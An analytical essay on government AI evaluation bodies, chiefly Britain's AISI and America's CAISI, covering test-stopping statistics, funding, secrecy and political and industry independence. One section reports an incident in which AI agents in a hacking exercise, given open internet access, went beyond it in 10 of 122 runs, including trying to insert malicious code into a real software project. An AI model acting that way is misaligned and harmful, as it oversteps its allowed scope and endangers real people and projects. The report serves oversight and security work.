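One way to save computing is to stop repeating a test once the answer is clear. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

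1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

To estimate a model's success rate on a task to within five percentage points, testers need about 384 attempts if the model succeeds half the time, but only 73 if it succeeds 95% of the time. If they gave every task 384 attempts, four-fifths of the attempts on the easier task would be unnecessary.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free program, optstop, that makes this decision during a test. Its statistical model is more elaborate than the formula above and combines results across tasks. The program stops the test when the estimate is precise enough or has stabilized, and otherwise completes the planned number of attempts. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores.

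Savings on long hacking tests would probably be smaller, because testers plan only about a dozen attempts. Stopping early is also risky when success is rare but serious. A model that breaks into a network once in 200 attempts may look harmless after 50. The program therefore requests more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### Tests that can do harm

Testing AI for dangerous abilities also means paying to contain it. AISI learned this in July 2026, when agents in one of its hacking exercises acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had given the agents access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have, and had switched off some safety filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a person reviewing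 the code rejected it.

AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through its general security monitoring. AISI had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

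AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A tester with 30 employees would have found it much harder to spare that many people.

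OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar incidents, so this one is not a strong argument for leaving the work to companies. It does suggest that a government that creates a testing body should also pay for its security. AISI planned to have METR review the incident, which was sensible because a public body that investigates itself has a conflict of interest too.

### CAISI's year

CAISI began 2026 with testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden administration. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but the White House removed him four days later. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

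On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also hand over models before release, which brought the number of developers to five. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Hindustan Times' sources said the White House had ordered the removal while officials finished an executive order on AI testing. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft, also on 5 May, and that page stayed online.

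President Trump signed the order in June. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models for the government, but it had little say in what the government did with the results. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer found little sign that CAISI's work had influenced the decision.

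Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also acting director of the centre, now called CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The reports that came out after the halt

CAISI published again within weeks of the reported halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished the work, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. Yet in August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still said that publication had ended.

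These accounts are compatible if officials made exceptions. Both July reports covered Chinese models and judged them to be behind the leading American ones. Officials may have allowed reports on foreign models while withholding those on American ones, or lifted the halt in July and then imposed it again. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

If the first explanation is right, the public got a misleading picture even if both reports were accurate. Readers would learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not of American ones. A drug company can mislead doctors in the same way by publishing only its successful trials. Nobody outside the government can tell how many assessments CAISI completed and withheld.

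### Security reasons and political ones

The administration has some good reasons to keep security officials close to this work. Criminals can learn from an assessment which model is best at hacking, and intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that a civilian office doesn't. CAISI had also lacked influence, and supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

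Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings that the tech industry or the White House dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. In August five Democratic senators called the administration's approach to restricting models "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a public framework set by law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

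Secrecy also extends beyond the details of attacks. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November officials withheld key documents about the voluntary testing system from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. They had reached an agreement with the group in September, after it sued for the information.

AISI works with Britain's intelligence agencies and still publishes test results on named American models, often within weeks. So a government can protect security without withholding nearly all its results, although American officials may have information about American companies' models that AISI doesn't.

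### Independence from companies is a separate matter

A government tester can still face pressure from the companies it tests. AISI recruited its chief technology officer from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Few people could do these jobs without such experience, but someone who has worked for a developer, or hopes to later, may go easy on it. AISI also needs companies' permission to test unreleased models, as METR does.

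CAISI has the same problem. OpenAI supports giving it more money. The company may value skilled testing, but it may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

One can reasonably object to a former Anthropic researcher overseeing tests of Anthropic's models. A rule barring all former employees from tests of their old company for two years would address that objection. Removing one director because of a quarrel with his former employer would make the centre less independent of politicians without making it more independent of industry. CAISI kept Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

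British politicians influence AISI too. In 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. That role helps AISI get the government's attention, but it could make the institute reluctant to embarrass the prime minister.

### When Washington asked companies to wait

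AISI's access to American models became uncertain in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

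A senior American official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A government that thinks a model could help attack its infrastructure has reason to examine it before any foreign body does, even an ally's. Each extra organisation with access also adds a risk of leaks.

But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. If the policy already existed then, it didn't always keep AISI out, and may only have put American testers first. A tester that goes second still has less time to work, and time is usually short before a release. British officials told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American tech companies.

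The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report on 12 October that the administration had dropped the request. The same month, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's budget does not protect it from another such request.

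### Fees on developers

The simplest way to supplement a small budget is to charge the companies. American drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, and these fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, and the typical time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

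The fees came with review deadlines, which the FDA negotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but the risk of rushed testing is real for AI as well, since developers would want quick tests in return for their fees.

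The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a better model in one respect, because a power company can't reduce its bill by complaining about an inspection. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, but it charges them under a published formula, and Congress still decides how much it can spend. If the six companies in the White House accord split Obernolte's $100 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year.

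Industry fees would remove the funding limit, but they would not make the tester independent of politicians. President Trump dismissed a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, even though industry fees funded the agency.

### Research centres and legal protection

The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists favours would help with hiring, because their staff aren't civil servants and can earn more. The centres would be better protected from company influence than a private evaluator that needs a company's invitation, but they wouldn't be better protected from a sponsoring agency that wanted to hide a result.

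A law could fix the centre's duties and require it to publish, so that officials couldn't simply tell it to stop. But that protection can fail easily, as it has at the Pentagon. Congress created an independent office in 1983 to oversee tests of new weapons, and the law requires it to post its annual reports online. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. In 2026 the office took its public reports off its website (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

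A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That may be true, but the same reasoning would justify hiding almost any critical report. A stronger law for AI testing would set a minimum budget, send results directly to Congress, and make officials justify each redaction to an inspector outside the department. Congress would also have to insist that the administration obey it.

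### Sharing the work

Countries can share the cost of building tests, and a result that several governments hold is harder for any one of them to suppress. AISI and its American counterpart agreed in 2024 to test models together, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows they could still do this after the June halt. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express.

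Sharing doesn't give institutes access to a model, however. If the US government told American developers not to share a model abroad, ten foreign institutes working together would have no more access than one. Partners would also need to agree in advance that each could publish its own findings, or the most secretive government would decide what all of them could publish.

Held-out tests, such as NIST's face recognition tests and CAISI's PortBench, solve only the narrower problem of developers training on the questions. A government can reuse such a test on many models, which lowers the cost per model, but it has to replace the questions as they leak.

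### How to tell whether a public tester is able and independent

A public tester's ability is easier to measure than its independence. Another institute could plant flaws in some copies of several models and ask the tester to find them, without saying which copies were sound. The tester would have only as much time as developers normally allow before a release. Its success rate and false alarms would be better measures of its ability than the number of models it had tested. A record of serious flaws that it found and the developer had missed would also help, provided the developer confirmed them.

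AISI and CAISI could check each other for national bias by separately testing the same American and Chinese models and publishing their results on the same day. If CAISI consistently rated American models higher than AISI did, CAISI would need to explain its choice of tests. Agreement between the two would be less conclusive because allies could share a bias, so a neutral institute should sometimes take part.

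To show independence from politics, a tester would need to list each assessment publicly soon after starting it, then add the date it finished and the reason for any delay. Anyone could then see whether reports on domestic models came out as often as reports on foreign ones. To show independence from industry, it would need to publish findings that a developer disputed and still get that developer's next model on time. Neither AISI nor CAISI has yet passed both tests with an American model.
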